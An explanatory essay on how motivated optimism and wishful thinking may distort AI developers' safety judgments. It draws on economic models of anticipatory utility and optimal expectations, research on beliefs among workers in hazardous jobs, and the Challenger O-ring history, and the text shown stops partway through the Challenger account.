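# Motivated optimism among AI developers and its effect on safety judgments

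## How a developer's hopes could distort a safety judgment

Motivated optimism means being more confident that things will go well than the evidence supports, partly because the belief is pleasant or useful. Economists have modelled such beliefs since the early 1980s, and researchers have looked for them in patients, investors, managers and voters. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most advanced systems also make many of the judgments about whether a system, or a step in building it, is safe enough. The people making those judgments often have money, careers and hopes that depend on the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists profit and national rivalry as forces behind risky AI development and suggests that motivated reasoning "may also be at play".

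"Developer" can mean a company that builds advanced AI or a person who works at one. Only the people have hopes, so any account of how hope distorts a company's decision has to start with them.

### A release decision

Suppose a team must decide whether to release a new model. In tests, the model usually refused to help with a cyberattack but sometimes helped, and nobody is sure the tests were good enough to bring out the worst it can do. The company has announced a launch date, and everyone on the team owns shares in the company. The team can launch on that date, or it can delay the launch to add safeguards, which will take time and may prove unnecessary.

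Developers can feel pleasure now at the thought of a successful launch, or dread at the thought of a disaster. Economists call these present feelings about expected events anticipatory utility. The feelings give a team a reason to prefer one reading of its tests over another. A team member who looks hard for flaws in bad results but accepts good ones with little scrutiny is engaged in motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants. It is wishful thinking when the motive is to feel better about the future. People can also reason this way for other reasons, such as protecting a reputation as a competent engineer. Declining a quick, free test because of what it might show is information avoidance.

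A developer's hopes can distort a safety judgment without anyone lying. Companies increasingly set out their reasons for releasing a model in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) regard writing one as an example of motivated reasoning, because the developer may be trying to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. They worry that a developer will measure hacking ability with stand-in tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. The developer could then truthfully report that the model failed an unusually hard task, and readers would conclude that it cannot hack.

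### Why a standard economic agent has no use for a false belief

In textbook economics, a belief is a probability used only to make decisions. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Such an agent can't gain, on average, from underestimating the probability of disaster. Either it makes the same choice it would have made anyway, or it launches when holding back would have been better.

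A free extra test has value if it could change the agent's decision, and otherwise the agent can ignore the result. The value of free information therefore cannot fall below zero, as Bénabou and Tirole (2016) point out in *Mindful Economics*. Molnar and Loewenstein also conclude, in *Thoughts and Players*, that such an agent will still make mistakes when evidence is thin, but has no reason to err in one direction and will overestimate a risk as often as underestimate it.

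The argument assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Even without anticipatory utility, a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to have a damaging test result on file.

When beliefs themselves feel good or bad, the team's estimate of the risk affects both its decision and how bearable the weeks before launch are. These two effects can conflict. According to Bénabou and Tirole, a person who gets bad news can face it, which leads to better decisions but means living with a grim prospect, or can respond defensively and feel better until the consequences arrive. The extra test now has a drawback, because it may disturb the team's peace of mind. If the bad result has already arrived, the team can still ignore or forget it, which is called denial in these models. Optimism can also be useful, because it keeps people working on hard projects and makes it easier for someone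 who sincerely believes in a product to convince others.

Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, expects more self-deception when a person's own mistakes do them little harm, when the consequences are far off, and when the person holds assets that are hard to sell. Release meetings seem to involve similar conditions. One engineer's vote rarely settles a launch, the worst harms might come much later, and employees often cannot sell their shares at will.

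That is a prediction from theory, and one set of experiments suggests that comfort alone is too weak a motive to carry it. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and adds a term for what the person wants. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true) it reads:

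new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the evidence + φ × (appeal of the claim being true − appeal of its being false)

For someone who reasons by the evidence alone, φ is zero. To isolate the last term, Thaler asked more than 1,500 people to estimate numbers such as the share of children with a certain leukaemia who survive five years. Each person gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, which was equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Since the person thought both directions equally likely, the message gave no clue about which source had sent it. Anyone who trusted the welcome message more was therefore influenced by what they wanted to be true. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), in which Thaler introduced the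 design, shows that common errors such as clinging to one's earlier view cannot produce this pattern either.

People rated good news about the world 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference well within the margin of error. But they rated news that favoured their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had outperformed expectations 8.5 points more likely. For the release team, this makes "we built this well" a more dangerous hope than "humanity will be fine". Thaler also cites an experiment by Barron in which money at stake did not seem enough to bias beliefs, so the shares may matter less than an outsider would assume. The null result for good news about the world is limited, though, because the leukaemia statistics had no bearing on the subjects' own futures, whereas an AI disaster could harm the people who caused it.

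### Five explanations for too little safety

Suppose the team launches without the safeguards, and an outsider who has seen the same test results thinks this is reckless. One possible explanation is distorted belief caused by motivated optimism, meaning that the team's hopes led it to estimate the risk as lower than the evidence supports. There are four competing explanations.

Selection can make one group's beliefs differ from another's through who joins and who leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. The blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives a toy case in which an action carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, people's estimates of that chance vary at random, and a company hires only those whose estimate is low enough to make the action acceptable. Everyone at the company is then mistaken about the risk without having deceived themselves.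 Resignations by the most worried employees would have the same effect.

In clear-eyed risk-taking, the team sees the danger accurately and launches anyway because it collects much of the gain while other people bear most of the loss. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), found that developers were keen to fix risks that threatened the product, such as poor performance, and less keen when a fix competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. Ordinary incentives are enough to explain this pattern, but the finding cannot rule out that developers judged a fix to be someone else's responsibility because that was convenient.

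A team may also tell customers and regulators that the risk is small while its members privately believe otherwise. In that case their reasoning may be sound, and an outsider who tries to correct it is wasting effort.

The simplest alternative to motivated optimism is honest error, where the team had poor evidence or did not know something it needed to know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term. The difference seems to reflect a gap in knowledge, though people who dislike the subject may also avoid reading about it, and people who already worry may read more.

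Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Private view of the risk | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | Too low | The estimate moves when the person's stake changes and the evidence does not; errors lean towards the hoped-for answer |
| Selection | Too low | The person held the same view before joining; the group's average shifts only as people come and go |
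| Clear-eyed risk-taking | Accurate | Confidential estimates match those of informed outsiders; making the developer bear more of the loss changes its conduct and leaves the estimates alone |
| Public statements that differ from private belief | Differs from the public one | Internal messages or confidential answers contradict what the same people say in public |
| Honest error | Wrong | People with no stake make the same mistake from the same evidence; the person welcomes free information and corrects the estimate |

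A real decision can fit more than one row. Bénabou and Tirole think that most organisational failures involve both bad beliefs and bad incentives, which reinforce each other. Greater liability could improve beliefs as well as conduct, because it makes comforting mistakes more expensive. A change in conduct therefore cannot show on its own whether a developer had distorted beliefs or knowingly took a risk. To tell which, someone must also measure the developer's risk estimates.

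### Why the tests are hard to run

A person's conclusion is weak evidence of how they reached it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two analysts reading the same reports of election irregularities. One updates honestly from a strong prior opinion and the other looks for support for a favoured outcome, but both can reach the same conclusion. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, find this problem throughout research on climate opinion, where a person who rejects a scientific report may be defending a belief or may distrust the source. An engineer who dismisses an outside critic of AI could likewise be defending a belief or distrusting the critic.

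The cleanest way to test whether a motive distorts judgment is to vary the motive by experiment, as Merola argues for political beliefs in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*. AI companies are unlikely to assign shares at random to measure the effect on their engineers' risk estimates. Researchers can instead make weaker comparisons, between people who have the same evidence but different stakes, or between one person's views before and after gaining a stake.

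Bénabou and Tirole give two further signs of a motivated belief. People get angry when someone challenges it, and education and analytical skill either don't protect against it or make it worse, because clever people are better at explaining evidence away. The claim about skill is in dispute, since *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with an unbiased benchmark and found that more analytical thinkers came closer to it. AI researchers' cleverness is therefore no evidence for or against distortion. Anger is also a weak sign, because people resent being unfairly accused of recklessness.

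Bénabou reports a study by Huffman, Raymond and Shvets of 239 store managers who competed every quarter for large bonuses. To learn what the managers privately believed, the researchers paid them for accurate predictions of their next ranking and kept the predictions from the firm. The managers were still too optimistic, and 68 percent remembered a recent ranking as better than it had been. A wish to impress their employer is unlikely to explain these errors.

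*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) warns that when people with a stake in an outcome are paid for predicting it correctly, measurement error can be mistaken for self-serving belief. The error arises because a prize may be worth more to the winner in one outcome than in another. In the extreme case, a prize for correctly predicting human extinction would be worthless because nobody could spend it.

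### Stating a risk and acting on it

Developers can act as if the probability of disaster were low even when they don't say it is. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes this and argues that the AI companies' actions are badly out of step with such numbers.

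The mismatch between developers' stated risk estimates and their actions is real, but it does not show that anyone secretly believes the risk is low. A person who thinks a rival will build the same system anyway may see little point in stopping. Another may consider the gamble worth taking, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately from failing to understand the risk. A third may state a high probability but ignore it when making decisions, which would be closer to denial. Inferring a probability from an action requires knowing what the person thought the alternatives were and who would be harmed if things went wrong.

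Developers' personal investments also need careful interpretation. Molnar and Loewenstein note that people are reluctant to bet against their own company, even when doing so would protect them, because the bet brings unwelcome thoughts or feels like betrayal. An engineer who keeps every share may be confident in the company, or may just not want to think about it failing.

People who warn of disaster can have motives too, and each side points out the other's. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collected arguments from the debate over AI risk. In these arguments, six speakers blamed complacency or denial for delays to safety work, while another attributed fear of extinction to male status anxiety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an AI safety researcher's paper about people who doubt the danger, ends with a declaration of interests. The author would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished and, like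 the developers, would benefit if humanity avoided extermination.

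## Models of one developer: optimal expectations and hazardous work

Predicting how far hope will distort a safety judgment requires specifying how the comfort of a low risk estimate trades off against the worse decisions it leads to. Several economic models do this for a person deciding alone.

### Anticipation without self-deception

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the standard theory of choice to include the feelings people have while waiting for an outcome, such as anxiety and hope. The standard theory assumes that decision makers feel nothing until the outcome arrives. Gollier and Muermann (2009), in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, call such people "stonemen".

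In Caplin and Leahy's model, people feel anxious but don't choose their beliefs, so they can reduce their anxiety only through their actions. An engineer in this model who must wait a year to learn whether a system is safe has an extra reason to make it safer, because doing so reduces anxiety during the wait. Anticipatory utility by itself can therefore make a developer more careful. Motivated optimism requires the further assumption that people's beliefs are biased towards what is pleasant to believe.

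### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker proposed in *Optimal Expectations* (2005) that people hold the beliefs that make their lives best on average, counting both the pleasure of hope and the harm from acting on it.

They use the word felicity for the satisfaction a person feels at a given moment. It includes memories of past satisfaction, present satisfaction, and anticipatory utility from satisfaction still to come. The person works out that last part with their own probabilities, which may be wrong. Well-being is felicity averaged over all T periods of the person's life:

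well-being = true expected value of [(felicity in period 1 + … + felicity in period T) / T]

Hopeful people enjoy the future they expect, so their felicity depends on what they believe, but the true probabilities determine how often their hopes fail. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize well-being, given that the person will act on them. In the model, for example, someone who enjoys expecting to be rich tomorrow cannot also save as if they will be poor.

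Brunnermeier and Parker put four restrictions on these beliefs. Probabilities cannot be negative, they must add up to one, and the probability of a chain of events must equal the product of the probabilities of its steps. Fourth, people cannot believe in something that is impossible. A person may feel sure that their lottery ticket will win, but cannot expect to win without a ticket. The model does allow people to treat a possible event as impossible. A developer could therefore dismiss a real danger altogether, but could not count on a safeguard that nobody has built.

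Brunnermeier and Parker think of belief formation in their model as hard-wired and subconscious, and their agents cannot tell that they are biased. They suggest that people approach a task hopefully ("This paper will be easy to write") and think harder about it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Pleasure is also the only motive for optimism in the model, and any change in behaviour caused by a distorted belief counts only as a loss. The model leaves out how optimism can help persuade investors or keep a tired team working, so it probably understates a founder's reasons for being hopeful.

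Someone with accurate beliefs would usually be better off being slightly more optimistic, because the added pleasure outweighs the harm from slightly worse decisions. Small mistakes near the best decision do little harm. For example, a person who is already spending the right amount on safety loses very little by spending slightly less. The pleasure of a rosier belief, however, grows roughly in proportion to the distortion. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order, meaning that halving a small distortion roughly halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter.

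### A worked example: how much safety effort to make

The following simplified example does not appear in Brunnermeier and Parker's paper. A disaster has true probability p, and a person believes the probability is q. The person chooses an amount of safety effort, s, which lowers the risk to p(1 − e·s), where e measures how effective the effort is. Effort costs k·s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The disaster would cause the person a loss of L.

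The person acts on their belief, so they make more effort until the cost of the next bit, k·s, equals the loss it seems to prevent, q·e·L. This gives

s = q·e·L/k

and someone who believes in half the risk makes half the effort.

Before the outcome arrives, the person dreads everything they expect to lose, including the cost of the effort. This dread has weight θ, and the real outcome has weight 1. The best belief is the one that minimises the total:

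θ·[q(1 − e·s)·L + k·s²/2] + [p(1 − e·s)·L + k·s²/2]

The two brackets are the same except that the first contains the believed risk and the second the true one. Putting in the rule for s and writing a for e²·L/k turns the total into

L·[θ(q − a·q²/2) + p − a·p·q + a·q²/2]

At its lowest point the slope with respect to q is zero, so θ(1 − a·q) + a(q − p) = 0. Now let m be the share of the risk that the person would remove if they believed the truth, which works out as a·p. For θ below 1, the best belief is

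q* = p(1 − θ/m)/(1 − θ), or zero when m ≤ θ

Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, with θ = 0.5, e = 1 and, first, m = 0.8. Someone who believed the truth would cut the risk to 2 percent. The best belief is 7.5 percent, which reduces effort by a quarter and leaves a risk of 4 percent, twice as high. The table shows why this belief is best, in units where the disaster would be a loss of 10,000 for the person.

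| Believed risk | Gain from feeling less dread | Cost of making less effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 8% | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 7.5% | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first percentage point of optimism brings three times as much relief as harm. At 5 percent the relief and the harm are equal, so the person would have been just as well off believing the truth.

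Now suppose m = 0.4, so even a fully informed person would cut the risk only from 10 percent to 6 percent. The best belief is then zero, so the person makes no effort and the whole 10 percent risk remains.

Denial is greatest where a person's own effort changes little. People who can remove only a small part of a danger must live with the rest, so they gain more by not believing in it. Those who can remove most of it have little left to dread once they act, and neglecting it would do them great harm. The National Academies similarly say that people prefer not to acknowledge everyday hazards they think they cannot avoid. *The Economics Of Illusion* (Akerlof, 1989) applies the idea to voters, who individually have almost no effect on an election and so have almost no incentive to use information without bias.

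Suppose an engineer at an AI company is identical to an executive except that the engineer's effort is half as effective. Because m depends on the square of effectiveness, the engineer has an m of 0.2 and the executive has 0.8. The executive believes the risk is 7.5 percent, while the engineer believes it is zero. If this is right, complacency should be worst among staff whose warnings don't change anything, who are not the group outsiders tend to suspect. Giving these staff real power over a launch should raise their estimates. The example leaves out that a chief executive may have more glory to look forward to.

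The result depends heavily on θ, the weight on anticipation. If θ = 1, the terms in q² cancel and the slope becomes 1 − m, which is positive whenever m is below 1. Every reduction in the believed risk, down to zero, then makes the person better off. Even someone who could have cut a 10 percent risk to 0.1 percent would be in full denial. Brunnermeier and Parker also use equal weights in their two-period investment problem, but their investors never ignore every possible loss. An investor who did so would bet as much as the market allowed and risk ruin, whereas a safety engineer who ignores a danger does nothing about it. Full denial is possible in the example partly because there is a limit to how badly the person can act on it.

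In the example, L covers only the person's own loss, so when a disaster would mostly hurt strangers, the extra risk falls on people whose losses are left out of the calculation. A low L also lowers m, which makes full denial more likely. That is hard to believe, because a person with little to lose also has little to dread. The result arises because the example puts no limit on how far a belief can drift from the evidence. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that such a limit may exist in reality, and suggest adding a penalty for larger distortions. With that penalty, full denial would require both strong personal dread and little control over the danger. This would fit Thaler's finding that people did not favour good news about leukaemia patients they had no connection with.

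### The worker who declines the helmet

George Akerlof and William Dickens brought the idea that people choose comforting beliefs about danger into economics with a 1982 paper on hazardous jobs. They drew on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In FEE's retelling, *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), higher wages first attract workers to dangerous jobs, and the discomfort comes later. Workers who think of themselves as sensible but do something dangerous every day can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the job is safe.

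Problems arise when protective equipment becomes available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker has a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost them $100,000, and that equipment arriving in a year will prevent it for $400. The equipment is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of $1,000. But the worker will buy it only if they still believe the risk is above 0.4 percent, and settled beliefs are slow to change. Staying that worried for a year is unpleasant, and the worker would pay $700 to avoid it.

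Staying alert therefore costs the worker $1,100, made up of $700 of worry and $400 for the equipment. Denial costs $1,000, the average loss from accidents. Because denial costs slightly less, the worker comes to believe that the job is safe and later declines the equipment. If the law makes the equipment compulsory, the worker can believe that the job is safe and still be protected, for $400. They are $600 better off than in denial without the equipment, even if they resent paying for something they think they don't need.

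As Brunnermeier and Parker describe Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers have accurate beliefs when they choose an industry and understand that they will later deceive themselves. In the invented case, such a worker would ask for at least $1,000 in extra pay if safety equipment were voluntary and at least $400 if it were compulsory, so an employer could also gain from requiring it. The worker might even ask for the requirement before starting the job.

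Other researchers doubt that this justifies regulation in practice. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, Viscusi complains that policymakers sometimes assume people are irrational when this would support government intervention, and that evidence on individual behavior often contradicts that assumption.

### What this predicts for someone who joins an AI company

A recruit considering an offer from an AI company resembles the worker choosing an industry. On Akerlof and Dickens's account, the recruit's estimate of the risk should be roughly accurate before they join and fall afterwards, even if they learn nothing new. The fall may be gradual. Yang (2025), who models how past actions change people's views, describes workers in high-risk industries who slowly become desensitised to danger and care less about safety regulations.

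*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) presents a model in which people's beliefs depend on the action they have chosen, and could change if they had to act differently. An engineer who moved from a product team to a safety team, or left the company, might therefore come to see the technology as more dangerous without any new evidence. The paper's examples include well-educated employees who worked with hazardous chemicals and substantially underestimated the risks, so a doctorate may not protect much against wishful thinking. The paper also cites work by Orhun and colleagues on how motivated reasoning could influence employees' beliefs about whether it was safe to return to work during the COVID-19 pandemic.

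If an employee's estimate of the risk fell after they joined a company, that would not prove self-deception, because they may have seen internal tests that gave them good reason to worry less. But honest learning should sometimes raise estimates, whereas self-deception should lower them, especially among employees who have the most to feel uneasy about.

Selection could also explain a confident workforce. Chikitani, writing about what workers' job choices reveal about the value they put on their lives, notes that when hazards are uncertain, the people in a job tend to be relatively optimistic about its dangers, which is why they took it. But Akerlof and Dickens's workers start with accurate beliefs and later lose them. Asking recruits for their risk estimates before they accept an offer, and again a year later, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

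The comparison with protective equipment is weakest on who benefits. A helmet protects the person wearing it, and Akerlof and Dickens argue for compulsory equipment because it leaves the worker better off. Safeguards on an AI system mostly protect people other than the developer, so a developer who judges the risks accurately may still decline them. Compulsory safeguards can therefore be justified even if developers aren't deceiving themselves.

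### Trouble inside the theory

The economist Ran Spiegler (2008) raised two objections to optimal expectations in *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics*. One is that adding an option that a person does not choose can change which of the other options they choose. Chen (2013) sets out this argument with three gambles in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*. The gambles are easier to follow with invented numbers and a release decision.

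Suppose a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and anticipation and outcomes have equal weight. Holding the model back brings 0 either way. A careful launch brings 1 if the model is safe and −3 if it isn't, an average of −1. A team that is certain of success enjoys the expected gain of 1 beforehand and then loses 1 on average, for a total of 0. This equals the total from holding back, so the team could do either.

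Suppose the team could also choose a reckless launch that brings 2 if the model is safe and −9 if it isn't. A team that is certain of success would pick the reckless launch, for a total of 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. To prefer the careful launch, the team has to believe the chance of success is no more than about 86 percent. That much doubt cuts the pleasure of anticipation from 1 to about 0.43, which leaves the careful launch with a total of about −0.57, so holding back is clearly best. Having the reckless option therefore rules out the careful launch, even though the team never takes the reckless option.

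Economists dislike this because they infer what people want from what they choose, and the inference fails if the ranking of two options depends on a third. It also makes a developer's beliefs harder to infer from a launch decision, because even the options the developer rejected can matter. The objection seems weaker as a reason to reject the model, because real people's choices may also be inconsistent in this way. Brunnermeier and Parker count the influence of unchosen options among the observed behaviours their theory can match.

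Gollier and Muermann point out that people with optimal expectations may prefer fewer choices, because having fewer ways to act on a false belief makes it safer to hold. With only one possible action, they believe the best possible outcome is certain. A developer who thinks competition leaves the company no choice but to build would be in much the same position, and the model would predict that the developer is very confident things will turn out well.

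Spiegler's other objection matters more for AI safety. He proved that people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model never avoid information. A person who has decided that a disaster is impossible can keep believing so after a warning, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero at zero, so that person has no reason to fear an extra test. Optimal expectations may therefore describe how a developer weighs a danger, but it cannot explain why the developer would rather not run a test. People do avoid information, and other models can explain this, including some in which people forget or suppress bad news.

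Researchers also disagree about what limits optimism. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the limit is the harm from bad decisions, so bias should shrink when accuracy matters more. Chen reports an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which it did not. Mayraz's own theory, in *Priors and Desires*, doesn't include this limit and holds that people give more weight to events that would benefit them. Someone who decides on a picnic becomes more confident of sunshine, while someone who plans to stay at home and doesn't care about the weather reads the forecast without bias.

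In a later paper, *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy treat optimism as limited by evidence. A false belief is harder to maintain the more easily evidence would expose it, so people interpret ambiguous signals favorably but struggle to ignore clear ones.

These theories lead to different predictions about an AI company. If the consequences of mistakes limit optimism, the people with the power to stop a launch should have the most accurate views. On Mayraz's account, that power should make no difference, and the people with the most to gain should be the most biased. Under Caplin and Leahy's later model, bias should be greatest for questions that tests can't yet answer well, such as whether a future system will behave safely in situations nobody has tried, and smallest for questions they can, such as whether last month's model gave out instructions for a cyberattack. Better tests would then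 make beliefs more accurate even if nobody's incentives changed.

### When it feels better to expect the worst

All of these theories tend to predict optimism, but many people prepare themselves for bad news. Gollier and Muermann explain this by adding disappointment to the model. A $5,000 bonus pleases a worker who expected nothing but disappoints one who expected $10,000. Someone training for a marathon can spend three months happily expecting a good result and risk disappointment on race day, or spend those months expecting a bad result and be pleasantly surprised.

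In their model, people choose an expectation to balance these feelings. They expect the worst possible outcome if anticipation has no weight, since that rules out disappointment, and the best if anticipation is all that matters. The weight on anticipation depends partly on the length of the wait, because a longer wait leaves more time to enjoy a hope. Optimism should therefore fade as the result approaches. Chen describes an experiment by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez that fits this pattern. Students predicted their exam scores optimistically a month before the exam, but pessimistically when they were about to get their results.

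In Chen's model, agents give more weight to losses than to equal gains, as people often do. They are too optimistic when the real chance of success is high and too pessimistic when it is low. The threshold depends on how much they dislike losses and how much they care about the future. If they care about the future as much as the present, they are always too pessimistic.

The most recent version, *Managed Expectations Theory* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 2025), proposes that people deliberately rate their chances lower than an objective outsider would, so that whatever happens feels better. In four experiments with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 adults, a good outcome brought more satisfaction when it had been unlikely, and a bad outcome hurt less when it had been likely. This supports the claim that gloomy expectations have an emotional benefit. The evidence that people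 lower their expectations to get this benefit is more indirect. The good outcomes that participants labelled "likely" happened far more often than the bad outcomes they labelled "likely", so participants apparently needed stronger grounds to call a good outcome likely. But people may also use "likely" as a warning, calling a serious danger likely because it deserves attention.

These models probably apply better to a developer's worries about a catastrophe from a future system than to worries about a product launch. Gollier and Muermann note that people lower their expectations when feedback is close and concerns them personally. A launch has a date, and its results arrive soon afterwards and reflect on the people who built the product, so a team might well brace for a poor reception in the final week. A catastrophe has no date, so a developer can enjoy years of hoping that it won't happen,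 and if it does, disappointment will be minor compared with the other harm. An engineer who is pessimistic about next week's launch could therefore still be too optimistic about the next decade.

Optimal expectations can also produce pessimists, though for a different reason. Brunnermeier and Parker model a market of identical investors who can bet for or against a risky asset. The true chance of a good result is 75 percent. In equilibrium, 78 percent of the investors believe the chance is 82 percent and buy the asset, while the other 22 percent believe it is 38 percent and bet against it. Each investor is hopeful about their own bet, and those who bet against the asset are as comfortable as those who buy it.

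By analogy, people who build AI and people who warn about it could disagree despite having the same evidence, with each side comfortable in its own belief. The analogy is limited because an investor who bets against an asset profits when it falls, whereas someone who warns of a catastrophe would suffer from it along with everyone else. The person giving the warning can instead look forward to recognition and influence before the catastrophe happens.

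### What workers in dangerous jobs believe

Surveys show that workers in the most dangerous industries, who would have the most to deny, know their jobs are dangerous. This suggests that workers do not routinely deceive themselves about danger. In Econlib's *Job Safety*, Viscusi describes a study that compared 496 workers' views with injury rates. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, such as making women's outerwear, 24 percent of workers considered their jobs dangerous. In industries with forty or more, such as logging, all of them did. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite an earlier finding of a positive correlation between workers' perceptions of risk and the risk in their industry.

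Workers also ask for extra pay to do dangerous work. Viscusi estimates this extra pay at $300 to $500 a year for a moderately risky blue-collar job, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. People who had convinced themselves that they were safe would have no reason to ask for it.

This is a serious problem for the simplest reading of Akerlof and Dickens, in which workers come to think a dangerous job is safe, but less of a problem for optimal expectations. In the worked example, if effort stays equally easy and effective while the true risk changes, a 5 percent risk leads to a belief of zero, a 10 percent risk to a belief of 7.5 percent, and a 12.5 percent risk to an accurate belief. Perceived danger rises with real danger, as it does in the survey, because a person has more to gain from preventing a large risk. A logger can also call the job dangerous and still underestimate the chance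 of being hurt. The survey asked whether a job was dangerous, which is much easier to judge than how dangerous it is.

Viscusi reports that people systematically overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. This is the opposite of the example, in which small risks are ignored and larger ones are recognized. Something other than the desire for comfort must therefore be shaping many of these estimates.

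Familiarity is one possible explanation for why workers underestimate some dangers. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies in which workers underestimated the dangers of routine tasks and overestimated those of rare or poorly understood ones. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, overestimated the risk of tasks with a dangerous reputation. In a survey of 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms, people associated risk mostly with disasters and major accidents, and much less with their ordinary work. Seabury and colleagues attribute this pattern to how easily an event comes to mind. If workers were instead playing down risks to feel better, they should play down disasters the most, since those are the most frightening. If AI developers resemble oil workers, they will take extinction seriously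 and get used to the small failures they see every day.

Singleton (2024), in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, compared workers' reports of their exposure to death on the job with actual fatality rates. The two were almost unrelated among workers without a high school diploma. They were most strongly related among more educated workers when the danger came from harmful substances, which people find especially dreadful. If dread led to denial, workers should perceive such hazards least accurately. Instead, these workers seem to have paid more attention to what frightened them, which is encouraging for an industry that employs many graduates. The result may still fit the idea that control limits denial, because educated workers can often move to a safer job.

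Bias can justify safety rules whether or not it comes from a wish for comfort. The argument for a legal ceiling on workplace risk in *Behavioral Bias in Occupational Fatality Risk* (Singleton, 2021) requires only that some workers misjudge the danger. The cause of the bias matters more when choosing a remedy less strict than a rule. Information can help a worker who has made an honest mistake, but might do little for one who would rather not know.

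Workers can see many of the hazards in these surveys and often hear about the injuries. Viscusi concedes that they know much less about poorly understood health hazards that nobody has yet drawn to their attention. AI developers are in a similar position with catastrophic risks. They have no injury rate to compare their estimates with, so they are freer to believe what they wish, and it would be harder for researchers to prove an estimate wrong.

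Surveys of current workers also miss those who have left. According to Viscusi, more than a third of workers who quit manufacturing jobs do so when they discover that the hazards are greater than they had believed. A survey of an AI company's current staff would have the same gap unless it also included people who had resigned.

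## Shared denial: the groupthink model and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of such a loss ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management.

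The accident is evidence for the engineers' estimate over management's. It happened on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000 if management's figure were correct, and about 22 percent if the engineers' figure were.

NASA management put the chance of failure for the main engines alone at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The lowest estimates came from NASA management and Rocketdyne, which had the most to lose from bad news about the engine, as motivated optimism would predict. The four groups may also have used different methods.

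A range safety officer and NASA officials used different methods to judge the reliability of the solid-fuel boosters. The officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past rocket flights. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

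That reply looks like wishful thinking, but Feynman offered two other explanations for management's number. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, in which case they didn't believe the figure they gave publicly. Or they may have sincerely believed it, which Feynman attributed to an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers.

### The warning before the launch

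Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters and Marshall supervised the work. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the problem to a 1977 test in which a joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. In 1978, Marshall engineers warned of catastrophic failure. Thiokol doubted that the test meant much.

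Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When boosters came back with burnt rings, both raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In January 1985, after a launch with the rings at 53°F, the coldest yet, engineers found that gas had blown past a main seal. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back. At 100°F it kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

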